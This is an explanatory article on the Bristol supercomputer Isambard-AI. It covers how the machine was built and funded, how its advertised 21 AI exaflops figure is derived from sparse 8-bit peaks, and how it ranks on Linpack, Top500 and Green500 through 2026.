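# Isambard-AI: its 2025 launch, its exaflops figure and its Top500 rank

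## What Isambard-AI is and how it came into service, 2023 to 2025

Isambard-AI is a supercomputer in Bristol, in the west of England, that researchers and companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The UK government paid for it, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it around Nvidia chips, and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, part of the University of Bristol, runs it. It stands on a former car park at the National Composites Centre, an industrial research centre on a science park at the edge of the city, and is named after the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. A small first phase started up in March 2024, and the full system followed in June 2025. A minister formally launched it on 17 July 2025 as the country's most powerful supercomputer, with a headline speed of 21 "AI exaflops".

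### Units and hardware

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or flop/s. Each operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10^18, a thousand times more.

The count means little without the precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) that the chip uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits. Most scientific simulation works at that precision, because small rounding errors can add up over billions of steps. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Much AI work needs only 16 or 8 bits, because a neural network's output depends on many rough contributions and rarely on the exact value of any one. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less time to fetch from memory, so a chip can process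 far more of them per second. Gilham (2024), in *Going fast*, a set of slides from the Bristol centre, puts one Isambard-AI server at about 260 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 flop/s) at 64 bits and about 16,000 at 8 bits.

Isambard-AI is built from Nvidia GH200 superchips, each of which joins a general-purpose Grace processor to a Hopper graphics chip, or GPU. The GPU does most of the arithmetic in AI work. Four superchips make up a node, or server, and programs can treat the node's 864 GB of memory as a single space, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). Each superchip also has its own 200-gigabit-per-second link to the network between nodes, which matters when one training job runs across hundreds of nodes. The whole machine has 1,362 nodes and 5,448 superchips, and therefore 5,448 GPUs. Phase 1 has 168 of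 the superchips and phase 2 has 5,280.

### Why the government wanted it

In March 2023 an independent panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice-president, reported on the UK's computing needs. Its report, the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), found that the country's public researchers shared fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100s, then a leading AI chip. Leonardo, a European public machine, had 14,000, and Meta had used 21,400 in 2022 to train its models. The panel asked for an "AI Research Resource" with at least 3,000 new top-specification chips to be in place by that summer.

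The government took up the idea and the name. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a programme that hands out time on machines. It began with two of them, Isambard-AI and Dawn, a Cambridge system with about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Successful applicants get computing hours and no money: one current route, in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. (UKRI is the state research funder, and Zenith is a later addition to the programme.)

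AI safety was a large part of the original case for Isambard-AI. Ministers announced the funding on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and tripled the AIRR budget from £100m to £300m. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* promised priority access for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team studying the risks of the most advanced models, and support for the new AI Safety Institute.

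### From 3,000 chips to 5,448

The available power determined the machine's size. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the designers' paper on the project, reports that officials asked supercomputer centres at the start of July 2023 which of them could supply space, power and support within 12 months. Bristol could, because it was already buying a smaller machine, Isambard 3, and had found a site for it with up to 5 megawatts of spare power. In mid-July Bristol proposed a system of 3,000 GPUs, the panel's minimum.

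The first call with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took place on 18 August. After a few weeks of talks, the department asked for the largest system that could run on 5 MW. Ministers named Bristol as the host on 13 September, saying only that the system would have "thousands" of GPUs. HPE won the contract in mid-October, and with Nvidia it fitted 5,448 superchips within the power limit. That is a little over 900 watts per superchip, including its share of the networking, storage and cooling.

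The price that ministers gave in November was £225m. McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors put the hardware at over £200m, including the data halls with their power and cooling plant, and the total at over £300m with five to six years of running costs, mostly electricity and then staff. The £225m is most likely the capital sum, since it is just above the hardware figure and far below the lifetime one. The terms of the government grant, in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*, make this slightly less certain, because they include utilities, security and staff as well as equipment and give no amount. But £225m could not have covered all of that on the designers' estimate, which is at least £75m higher, so some or all of the running costs must be extra. The lifetime figure of £300m for Isambard-AI is also unrelated to the £300m for the AIRR, which covered two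 machines.

Most of the capital went on chips. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* values each superchip at around £25,000, so the full set comes to about £136m, or two thirds of the hardware figure.

### Prefabricated halls and liquid cooling

Bristol had nowhere to put such a machine. Its first two Isambard computers had been in the Met Office's data centre in Exeter, which was no longer an option. According to University of Bristol (2024) slides by Sadaf Alam, the project's chief technology officer, commercial data centres were expensive and could not take liquid-cooled cabinets drawing hundreds of kilowatts, while a new building would cost even more and take too long. The team chose a modular data centre, a hall made in sections at a factory, with separate sections for the power and cooling equipment.

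The project saved time because the factory made the hall while contractors laid the concrete base and brought in power, water and network cables. A conventional project finishes the building before installing the equipment. The location also helped, since planning permission on the science park took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. For phase 2, ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025) reports that HPE built the cabinets at its factory in Czechia and that crews then moved them into the hall within 48 hours.

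Liquid cooling saved time less directly, by making the machine small enough for the site. The car park had about 550 square metres for more than 5,000 GPUs and all their transformers, pumps and chillers. Each HPE cabinet holds 440 superchips, so phase 2 needs 12 cabinets. The designers compared this with an Nvidia system that holds 256 superchips in 16 cabinets. At that density, phase 2 would have needed 330 cabinets. Chips packed as tightly as Isambard-AI's produce more heat than fans can readily clear, so metal plates sit directly on them. Coolant runs through the plates in a closed loop and carries the heat to a separate water circuit, which releases it outdoors. The water can enter at up to 32°C, so the designers expected not to need chillers for 98% of operations.

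It also left more of the 5 MW supply for computing. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the site's total power as about 1.06 times what the computer draws, compared with 1.9 to 2.0 times for traditional air-cooled machines. On a 5 MW supply, that leaves roughly 4.7 MW for computing, where air cooling would have left about 2.6 MW. An air-cooled machine of the same size would have had to wait for a bigger grid connection.

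### Phase 1 and its first users

Work on the first concrete base began in the last week of November 2023. Phase 1 would share a hall with Isambard 3, and trucks delivered it in parts on 11 March 2024. The crew put the hall together in 24 hours and started installing computers the next day. On 26 March, five days before the grant's deadline for phase 1, they powered up all 168 superchips and successfully repeated the factory tests.

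Users came later, though the sources differ on when. In May the university declared the machine "officially online", and University of Bristol's *Ground-breaking moment for science, innovation and technology* (2024) named the AI Safety Institute among those likely to start work that month. According to Alam's July slides, the team was then bringing on early users, whose projects included BritLLM, an effort to build open language models for the UK; a check for skin-tone bias in skin cancer data; and a system for spotting rare great ape behaviours on video. Gilham's November slides and Green's *Update on Isambard-AI and Isambard-3* (2024) instead date this step to August and September. The later dates are safer because Gilham and Green were describing past events.

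These early users came by arrangement, many through eight-week "technical readiness" projects that helped the centre prepare the service. In December 2024 Green still described phase 1 as in "technical preparatory access", with no general call for applications yet. On 14 January 2025 UKRI invited researchers and businesses anywhere in the UK to ask for early access, in its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025). By Bristol's count, almost 60 projects, including some on AI safety, had used around 100,000 GPU hours between the start of the year and June. The 160 superchips open to users could have supplied about six times as many hours, so phase 1 was fairly lightly used.

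### Phase 2, the delay and the launch

Contractors broke ground for phase 2 on 3 June 2024. The timetable was already tight, because in April the designers had expected the second hall that summer and the full system in production by the end of the year. In July Alam said the hardware would arrive in autumn. In December Green said it would arrive early in 2025, which it did. The University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025) records that the team started to power everything up in the first week of June 2025, and NVIDIA's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s Most Powerful AI Supercomputer, Goes Live* dates the full 5 MW system to that month. The table compares the dates in the grant terms and the designers' paper with what happened.

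| Step | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 running | By 31 March 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
| First users on phase 1 | May or June 2024 | August to September 2024 |
| Phase 2 hardware on site | Summer 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Phase 2 running | By 30 September 2024 | June 2025 |
| Full machine in regular use | By the end of 2024 | August 2025 |

The grant terms had allowed for factors outside the university's control that might slow the installation. Isambard-AI went ahead after the July 2024 election, although ITPro reports that the new Labour government scrapped £1.3bn that its predecessor had earmarked for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and for expanding the AIRR.

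Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, pressed a ceremonial switch at the National Composites Centre on 17 July 2025. The machine had been running for weeks by then and already ranked 11th in the June 2025 edition of the Top500, a league table of supercomputers. Bristol's own timeline lists "real users from August", and more than 80 teams had applied by launch day. The UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*, published the same day, gave priority to projects that served economic growth and the health service, a shift in emphasis since Bletchley Park. It also promised to expand the AIRR twentyfold within five years.

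According to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*, the team completed in under two years "what usually takes four to five". The launch did come 23 months after the August 2023 call, but the usual timescale is less certain. Other Bristol pages give it as three to five years, and none of them names the projects behind the comparison. Suppliers told the 2023 review panel that even an exascale machine, several times larger than Isambard-AI at 64-bit precision, would take around 18 months from contract to operation. Isambard-AI took about 20. Suppliers' estimates tend to be optimistic, and this one may have assumed a building ready to receive the machine, which Bristol did not have. Twenty months still looks quick for a project that started from a car park, though the designers had planned on 12.

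## How the figure of 21 AI exaflops is reached

The figure of 21 AI exaflops is the number of superchips multiplied by the highest speed Nvidia specifies for each one when it calculates with 8-bit numbers. In April 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put that speed at about 4 petaflop/s and the whole machine's at "over 21 ExaFLOP/s". They could not have measured the whole machine's speed, because phase 2 did not start up until more than a year later.

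NVIDIA's data sheet for the GH200 gives a more exact value of 3,958 teraflop/s, so 5,448 superchips would total 21.6 exaflop/s. ITPro's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s most powerful and sustainable supercomputer* gives a speed of 647 petaflop/s at 8 bits for the 168 superchips of phase 1. That is 3.85 petaflop/s each, or 21.0 exaflop/s for the full machine. The reason for the 3% difference is unclear, but both figures must come from the same line of the data sheet, because the next highest speed for a single superchip is only half as large. The data sheet qualifies the 3,958 figure with the note "With sparsity".

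### What sparsity adds

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Many weights are close to zero and barely affect the output. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs can take advantage of this if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are exactly zero, a pattern known as structured sparsity. The chip then stores only the other two weights and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero.

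Multiplying the weights 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.5 by four inputs and adding up the results normally takes eight operations: four multiplications and four additions. With sparsity, the chip skips the zeros and does four operations in half the time, but the peak figure still counts eight. For this reason, NVIDIA (2022) labels the doubled numbers for the H100, the GPU inside the GH200, "effective" teraflops. Isambard-AI can do at most 10.8 exaflop/s of actual 8-bit arithmetic, and the other half of the 21.6 exaflop/s figure counts operations that the chips skip.

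A developer has to create the zeros, typically by training the network as usual, setting the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero, and then training it a little longer to recover the lost accuracy. The extra work can be worthwhile for a finished model that will handle millions of requests.

Sparsity helps much less during training. At each step, a layer needs one large matrix multiplication to compute its output, another to pass the error back to the previous layer, and a third to work out how its weights should change. The third doesn't multiply by the weights, so zeros among them don't reduce the work.

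### Which peak suits which work

The table multiplies three peaks from Nvidia's data sheet by 5,448.

| Arithmetic | Peak per superchip | Whole machine | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 teraflop/s | 21.6 exaflop/s | Running finished models that have the pattern of zeros |
| 8-bit without sparsity | 1,979 teraflop/s | 10.8 exaflop/s | Running other finished models at 8 bits; parts of some training runs |
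| 16-bit without sparsity | 990 teraflop/s | 5.4 exaflop/s | Most training |

The peak falls from 10.8 to 5.4 exaflop/s when calculations use 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. In one of Hopper's two 8-bit formats, a number has one bit for its sign, four for its scale and three for its digits, which gives about one significant decimal digit. A trained model can often work with that precision, but training adjusts weights by tiny amounts that such coarse rounding would wipe out, so developers commonly keep to 16 bits or mix the two. Nvidia's software for the H100 can choose between 8 and 16 bits for each layer, and a training run that uses it has a ceiling between 5.4 and 10.8 exaflop/s. McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors describe the 21 exaflop/s as performance "for LLM training", meaning the training of large language models, but the figure fits that work least well.

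Finished models are often limited instead by how fast the GPU can read its memory. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the GPU must read the model's weights from memory, at up to 4 terabytes per second on these chips. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte and is used in two operations per token, so a GPU serving a single user can do no more than about 8 teraflop/s, or 0.4% of its 8-bit peak without sparsity. It would have to serve about 250 users at once before arithmetic speed became the limit.

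### The case for quoting the highest figure

Suppliers routinely quote the sparse 8-bit peak. NVIDIA's web page for the H100 lists only the 3,958 teraflop/s figure, with an asterisk, and in 2022 the company advertised a group of 256 H100s as "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute" (FP8 is the 8-bit format). If Bristol had announced 10.8 exaflops, Isambard-AI would have looked half as fast as an identical machine quoted at its sparse peak. Machines with Hopper chips compare the same way whichever row is used for both, since each row is half the one above it.

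That defence works only if everyone counts the same way on similar chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also compute with 4-bit numbers, at roughly twice their 8-bit speed or more, so a supplier can double the headline figure again by quoting 4-bit performance. To compare figures, readers also need to know how each was counted. The designers stated the precision but did not mention sparsity, and Nvidia's launch announcement gave "21 exaflops of AI performance" without stating either.

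### Why training runs below peak

A chip's peak is itself the product of its number of tensor cores (circuits that multiply matrices, of which the H100 has 528), the operations each core can finish in a clock cycle, and the clock speed. The chip would reach this peak only if every tensor core were busy on every cycle.

Even a program that only multiplies large matrices falls short of that. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training language models on three supercomputers, cites an Nvidia guide in which a GH200 sustained 813 teraflop/s at 16 bits, or 82% of its peak. At that rate, Isambard-AI's superchips would together reach 4.4 exaflop/s.

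Training loses more because some steps, such as rescaling a layer's outputs, move a lot of data for very little arithmetic and leave the tensor cores idle. Chips that share a training job also have to combine their results at every step. *Performance and Power* (2024) reports that a GH200 alone in its server trained a small language model 20% faster than one in a server with several, and attributes part of the gap to communication. The single chip also used 20% more energy, so it may have been faster simply because it had a higher power limit.

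Engineers combine all these losses in one ratio, model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

The parameters are mostly the network's weights. Each parameter requires about six operations per token, two as the token passes forward through the network and four as the error passes back. The definition in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. For the H100, the paper uses a peak of 989.4 teraflop/s, which is the 16-bit value without sparsity. Engineers who measure training on a machine like Isambard-AI therefore start from 5.4 exaflop/s, a quarter of the advertised figure.

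The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a recent example of how low the ratio can be. Training ran at 21% of the 16-bit peak when steady but averaged 18%, because the run took time to get back up to speed after each restart. At 18% of its own 16-bit peak, Isambard-AI would do just under 1 exaflop/s. This is only a rough guide, since Beam was trained on newer B300 chips, and a model that is easier to divide among chips could reach a considerably higher percentage.

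Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23 operations. On all 5,448 superchips, the run would take about five and a half hours at 21.6 exaflop/s, but five days at Beam's average efficiency.

### Measurements on Isambard-AI itself

Nobody appears to have published a training speed in flop/s for Isambard-AI. The designers' paper reports two early AI results from phase 1, which the team collected in a few days without tuning. One is the time a single node took to train BERT-Large, a language model from 2018. The other is the speed of a 70-billion-parameter model running on the Grace processor, without the GPU. Both results helped check that the hardware and software worked, but neither can be scaled up to a figure for 5,448 GPUs.

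HPL-MxP is a standard test of low-precision arithmetic on a whole machine. It uses the same kind of problem as Linpack, the benchmark behind the Top500, but lets the computer do most of the work at lower precision and then refine the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the ten best HPL-MxP scores as of June 2026, and Isambard-AI is not among them.

Isambard-AI's absence from the HPL-MxP top ten doesn't show that Bristol never submitted a score, because the machine would probably have missed the top ten anyway. JUPITER, a German machine built from the same kind of superchip, reached 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, 7.9 times its Linpack speed. TOP500 lists Isambard-AI's Linpack result as 216.5 petaflop/s. The same ratio would give it about 1.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, below the tenth machine's 2.0 exaflop/s.

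Lockwood writes in *HPL-MxP* that 8-bit entries to the benchmark began to appear around November 2025 and roughly doubled the scores, although the machines were solving the same problem to the same accuracy. The rules now require at least 16 bits, so an 8-bit speed like the one behind the 21 exaflops figure would no longer qualify, even if someone had measured it.

### The government's definition and its target for 2030

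The box headed "AI ExaFLOPs Explained" in the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) defines an exaflop only as a number of calculations per second. It doesn't mention precision or sparsity, or explain what the word "AI" adds.

The roadmap describes the promised twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource as growth from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. But the 21 covers only Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's launch release gave a total of 23 for Isambard-AI and Dawn, which would make 420 about an 18-fold increase.

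The missing definition matters more for the target than this discrepancy does. If the government buys newer chips and counts their 4-bit peak, 420 AI exaflops could mean as little as 210 at 8 bits. The 4-bit figure could still describe the new machines fairly, but 210 is ten times Isambard-AI's figure, which is half the growth that the target implies.

### The calculator comparisons

The government and the university both expressed these speeds as years of human effort, with everyone doing one calculation per second. A reader can check their figures by dividing the machine's operations in one second by the number of people, which gives the seconds each person needs, and then dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year. The table assumes a world population of 8.2 billion and a UK population of 69 million.

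| Who calculates | Speed to match | Published time | Time worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 21 AI exaflops | 80 years | 81 years |
| One billion people | 21 AI exaflops | 665.45 years | 665 years |
| One billion people | 420 AI exaflops | 13,316 years | 13,309 years |
| Everyone in the UK | 23 AI exaflops | 85,000 years | 10,600 years |

Three of the four are sound. Bristol's launch release applies the 80-year figure to Isambard-AI, while the UK government's release of the same day applies it to the whole AI Research Resource. The figure fits Isambard-AI better, because the world would need 89 years to match the whole resource's 23 AI exaflops. The two decimal places in 665.45 are false precision, since rounding 21.6 down to 21 had already lowered the result by 18.

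Bristol's figure of 85,000 years is eight times too high. It would be about right for a country of 8.6 million people. The release also says that everyone in the UK would have had to start more than 80,000 years before Stonehenge was built. Stonehenge is about 5,000 years old, so the corrected starting point is some 5,600 years before it was built.

All four comparisons also treat an AI operation as equal to a sum on a calculator. The headline speed counts operations on numbers with about one significant digit, and half of those operations are multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A pocket calculator shows eight digits or more, which is closer to 64-bit arithmetic. The world's population would need about ten months to match one second of Isambard-AI's work at the 64-bit speed it reached on Linpack.

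## What the Linpack test measured and where it placed the machine

Isambard-AI's Top500 rank is based on one Linpack measurement from 2025, in which most of the machine solved a system of 10.4 million equations at an average of 216.5 petaflop/s. The figure of 21 AI exaflops is about 100 times higher, but it comes from multiplying a data-sheet value rather than timing a real calculation.

### How the test works

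Two equations are enough to show the method. Take 4x + 2y = 16 and 2x + 5y = 16. Subtracting half of the first from the second removes x and leaves 4y = 8, so y is 2. Putting that back into the first equation gives x = 3. Linpack does the same with millions of unknowns:

1. The operators choose n, the number of equations, and the program fills an n-by-n table of coefficients (a matrix) with random numbers.
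2. The program cuts the matrix into square blocks and deals them out among the GPUs in rotation, so that all of them have work until near the end.
3. It takes a narrow strip of columns and eliminates those unknowns. Before each elimination it moves the row with the largest coefficient to the top, because dividing by a small number would magnify rounding errors.
4. The GPUs that hold the strip send their results to the others, and every GPU updates its share of the remaining matrix. This update is a multiplication of large matrices and accounts for nearly all the arithmetic.
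5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 on a shrinking matrix until one unknown is left, then works backwards to find the rest.
6. It puts the solution back into the original equations and checks that the error is no larger than 64-bit rounding would explain.

When m equations remain, removing one unknown takes about 2m² operations, a multiplication and a subtraction for each of roughly m² coefficients. Adding these from m = n down to 1 gives about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic and forbid methods that reach the answer in fewer operations. The chips therefore perform every operation the score counts, whereas a peak quoted with sparsity includes operations they skip.

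### The run on Isambard-AI

TOP500's entry for the machine gives n as 10,399,744, so the number of operations was:

(2/3) × 10,399,744³ ≈ 7.5 × 10^20

At 216.5 petaflop/s, that takes about 3,460 seconds, or 58 minutes.

The entry also lists 1,028,160 "cores", which shows how much of the machine took part. For machines with GPUs, this count adds the CPU cores to the GPUs' streaming multiprocessors, the units that contain their arithmetic circuits (The Next Platform, 2025). A GH200 superchip has 72 CPU cores and 132 multiprocessors, or 204 in total. Dividing 1,028,160 by 204 gives 5,040 superchips, or 1,260 of the 1,362 nodes. Dividing phase 1's 34,272 cores by 204 gives exactly 168 superchips, so 204 must be the right divisor.

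The 1,260 nodes tested probably all belonged to phase 2, which has 1,320. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who organise the Top500, name the entry "Isambard-AI phase 2" in their June 2026 list data and list phase 1 separately. The other 60 nodes may have been faulty or in reserve, since one failing node can ruin an hour's run. Leaving them out did not affect the ranking, because even all 5,448 superchips, at the same speed per superchip, would have reached only about 234 petaflop/s, below the tenth machine's 241.2.

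At eight bytes per coefficient, the matrix took up 865 terabytes, nearly 80% of the memory in those nodes. The GPUs have 96 GB of memory each, which would have held little more than half of the matrix, so the run must have used the Grace processors' memory as well. Operators accept that complication because a bigger problem gives a better score. Halving n would cut the data to a quarter and the arithmetic to an eighth, so the GPUs would spend more of their time waiting for data.

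The entry's theoretical peak, or Rpeak, is 278.58 petaflop/s for the hardware in the run. Isambard-AI reached 78% of that, but the percentage depends on how the peak is calculated. TOP500's figure comes to 55 teraflop/s per superchip, while Gilham's slides imply about 65, which would put the run's efficiency at 66%. The lower peak probably assumes a slower clock, closer to what the chips can sustain under heavy load.

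It is fairer to compare Isambard-AI with other machines that use the same chips. Phase 1 reached 44.2 teraflop/s per superchip on Linpack, and the 2025 run reached 43.0. Alps, a Swiss machine with the same HPE hardware and about 10,400 superchips, reached 41.8. Speed per superchip normally falls slightly as machines get larger, because more chips have to exchange results at every step. Isambard-AI performed about as well as its hardware allows, and slightly better than the 200 petaflop/s that Data Center Dynamics gave in 2024 as the full machine's expected Linpack speed.

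### Why the score is a hundredth of 21 exaflops

Four differences separate the Linpack score from the advertised peak, and one of them accounts for most of the gap.

| Change | Divide by | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak: 8-bit, with sparsity, 5,448 superchips | | 21.6 exaflop/s |
| Count only operations the chips perform | 2 | 10.8 exaflop/s |
| Use 64-bit numbers | 36 | 301 petaflop/s |
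| Use 5,040 superchips | 1.08 | 279 petaflop/s |
| Take the measured speed, not the peak | 1.29 | 216.5 petaflop/s |

Precision affects speed so much because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of significant digits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, and a number in the 8-bit format described earlier has four. Multiplying two numbers means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes 2,809 one-digit products at 64 bits and 16 at 8 bits. The difference in speed is smaller than that ratio because the circuits that add and move numbers grow more slowly as digits are added.

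Only the last of the four steps reflects a shortfall in the machine's performance. Even a perfect Linpack run on every superchip would have reached only about 300 petaflop/s, a seventieth of the advertised figure.

### The June 2025 list

The table combines the top ten in TOP500's *June 2025* (2025) with Isambard-AI's own entry.

| Rank | Machine | Owner or operator | Linpack speed (petaflop/s) |
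|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1,742.0 |
| 2 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1,353.0 |
| 3 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 1,012.0 |
| 4 | JUPITER Booster | EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich, Germany | 793.4 |
| 5 | Eagle | Microsoft, US | 561.2 |
| 6 | HPC6 | Eni, an Italian energy company | 477.9 |
| 7 | Fugaku | RIKEN, a Japanese research institute | 442.0 |
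| 8 | Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 434.9 |
| 9 | LUMI | EuroHPC and CSC, Finland | 379.7 |
| 10 | Leonardo | EuroHPC and CINECA, Italy | 241.2 |
| 11 | Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, UK | 216.5 |

EuroHPC is a joint European programme that buys supercomputers and shares them among its members. JUPITER's score was preliminary because engineers were still bringing the machine into service and had tested only part of it.

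El Capitan was eight times as fast as Isambard-AI, and LUMI, in ninth place, was 75% faster. Leonardo was only 11% faster, and it used nearly 14,000 older A100 chips, compared with Isambard-AI's 5,040 GPUs. This shows how much 64-bit speed had improved between the two generations of Nvidia chips.

### From 11th place to 15th

Isambard-AI's score has not changed since June 2025, but its rank has fallen by four places as faster machines have joined the list.

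| List | Isambard-AI's rank | New machines above it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 11th | |
| November 2025 | 11th | None |
| June 2026 | 13th | LineShine (1st), HPC7 (6th) |
| November 2026 | 15th | HANGANG (12th), Lux (14th) |

In November 2025 The Next Platform counted 45 new machines on the Top500 list, but none scored higher than Isambard-AI. JUPITER's score rose to 1 exaflop/s, which did not change Isambard-AI's rank because JUPITER was already ahead of it.

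The first machines to overtake Isambard-AI appeared in June 2026. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, took first place with 2,198 petaflop/s. It uses Chinese general-purpose processors and no GPUs, because US export controls had cut the centre off from American GPUs. HPC7, Eni's second machine in the top ten, reached 571.5 petaflop/s. Isambard-AI was then 4% ahead of the 14th machine, Tuolumne, a smaller relative of El Capitan.

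HANGANG, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, followed in November 2026. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian report on that list, gives its score as 342.6 petaflop/s and says it uses the same HPE and GH200 platform as Isambard-AI. HANGANG overtook Isambard-AI because it is larger, since reaching that score at Isambard-AI's speed per superchip would take about 8,000 superchips.

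Lux belongs to the US Department of Energy and is one of two machines the department is developing with the chipmaker AMD in a $1 billion deal, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). It ranks between Leonardo and Isambard-AI, so its score is between 216.5 and 241.2 petaflop/s.

Owners can run the test again and submit a better result, as Livermore did when it raised El Capitan's score from 1,742 to 1,809 petaflop/s. Bristol has not done so and would gain little, because even a run on every node would probably move Isambard-AI up by one place at most.

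### The Green500 result belongs to phase 1

The Green500 ranks the machines in the Top500 by Linpack speed per watt. Isambard-AI's well-known Green500 rankings are for phase 1, which had 168 superchips. The full machine has no Green500 ranking because its Top500 entry has no power figure.

Phase 1 entered the lists in June 2024 with a score of 7.42 petaflop/s and an efficiency of 68.8 gigaflop/s per watt (a gigaflop/s is 10^9 flop/s). Its score has not changed since.

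| List | Phase 1 on the Green500 | Phase 1 on the Top500 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2nd | 128th |
| June 2025 | 4th | 183rd |
| June 2026 | 4th | 239th |

In June 2025 the three systems ranked above phase 1 for energy efficiency were JEDI, a small test system for JUPITER, and two French machines, ROMEO-2025 and Adastra 2. A year later TOP500 ranked KAIROS in Toulouse first, ROMEO-2025 second and an extension of Levante, a German climate computer, third. All three use the same GH200 superchips as phase 1, but their cabinets come from a different manufacturer. Phase 1 has fallen far less in the efficiency ranking than in the speed ranking, because many newer machines are larger but few use much less energy per operation.

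The efficiency score also seems to come from a different run. Dividing 7.42 petaflop/s by the listed power of 117 kilowatts gives 63 gigaflop/s per watt, but the score is 68.8. Several other machines near the top of the list show a similar mismatch. This is most likely because owners may submit a second run for the Green500, with the chips set to use less power and run somewhat slower.

The phase 1 result can't be assumed to hold for a machine 32 times its size. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) notes that larger systems tend to be slightly less efficient than smaller ones with the same technology. Alps is the best guide to the full Isambard-AI. Its listed speed and power give 61 gigaflop/s per watt, and at that rate Bristol's Linpack run would have drawn about 3.5 MW. The tenth-ranked machine on the June 2025 Green500 achieved 65.4 gigaflop/s per watt, so the full Isambard-AI would probably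 have ranked just outside the top ten, although a run tuned for efficiency might have put it inside.

Nvidia's launch announcement gave fourth place to Isambard-AI without mentioning phase 1, and the University of Bristol later wrote that the machine "launched at #2". Both rankings are real, but they apply only to phase 1, which has 3% of the superchips.

### What the ranking leaves out

The Top500 tests one kind of arithmetic, and a different test can reverse the order. CHIE-4, a machine with newer Nvidia B200 chips at the Japanese company SoftBank, was 21st in June 2026 with 135.4 petaflop/s, well below Isambard-AI. On HPL-MxP, which allows lower precision, it reached 3.3 exaflop/s, almost twice the 1.7 exaflop/s that Isambard-AI would probably reach. LineShine has more than double JUPITER's Linpack speed, but both reached 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP. The Top500 can therefore put two machines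 in the wrong order for a buyer who wants to train AI models.

Linpack also overstates how fast machines run many scientific programs. It performs about seven million operations for every coefficient in a matrix the size of Bristol's, so memory speed has little effect on the result. A simulation of weather or of air flowing over a wing may do only a few operations on each number before it needs the next one. The organisers publish a second benchmark, HPCG, that behaves more like these simulations. Alps reached 3.67 petaflop/s on it in June 2025, less than 1% of its Linpack speed. Isambard-AI was not in the HPCG top ten. At the HPCG-to-Linpack ratios of Alps and HANGANG, it would have scored between 1.8 and 2.7 petaflop/s, enough for a place in that top ten, so Bristol probably had not submitted a result.

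Machines that are never submitted leave a larger gap in the list. The organisers rank only systems whose owners send in a score, and The Next Platform points out that some owners run Linpack while testing a new machine but don't share the result. Some companies do submit their AI clusters. Besides Microsoft's Eagle, the June 2026 list included clusters from two AI cloud companies, Nebius in 15th place and Core42 in 18th. But most AI companies have little reason to take part. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running the test as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. Bristol's successful run alone used about 4,850 GPU hours, and a team usually needs several attempts to find the best settings. A university gets publicity from the result, but a company could have sold that time or used it to train a model.

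Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and TOP500 put the "Historic Low" in the headline of its announcement. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, relays an explanation from the organisers that appeared in the magazine Network World. The organisers think growth has moved to "AI factories", which are data centres for training and running AI models. They also see a move from capability systems, which devote a whole machine to one hard problem, to capacity systems, which handle many jobs at once.

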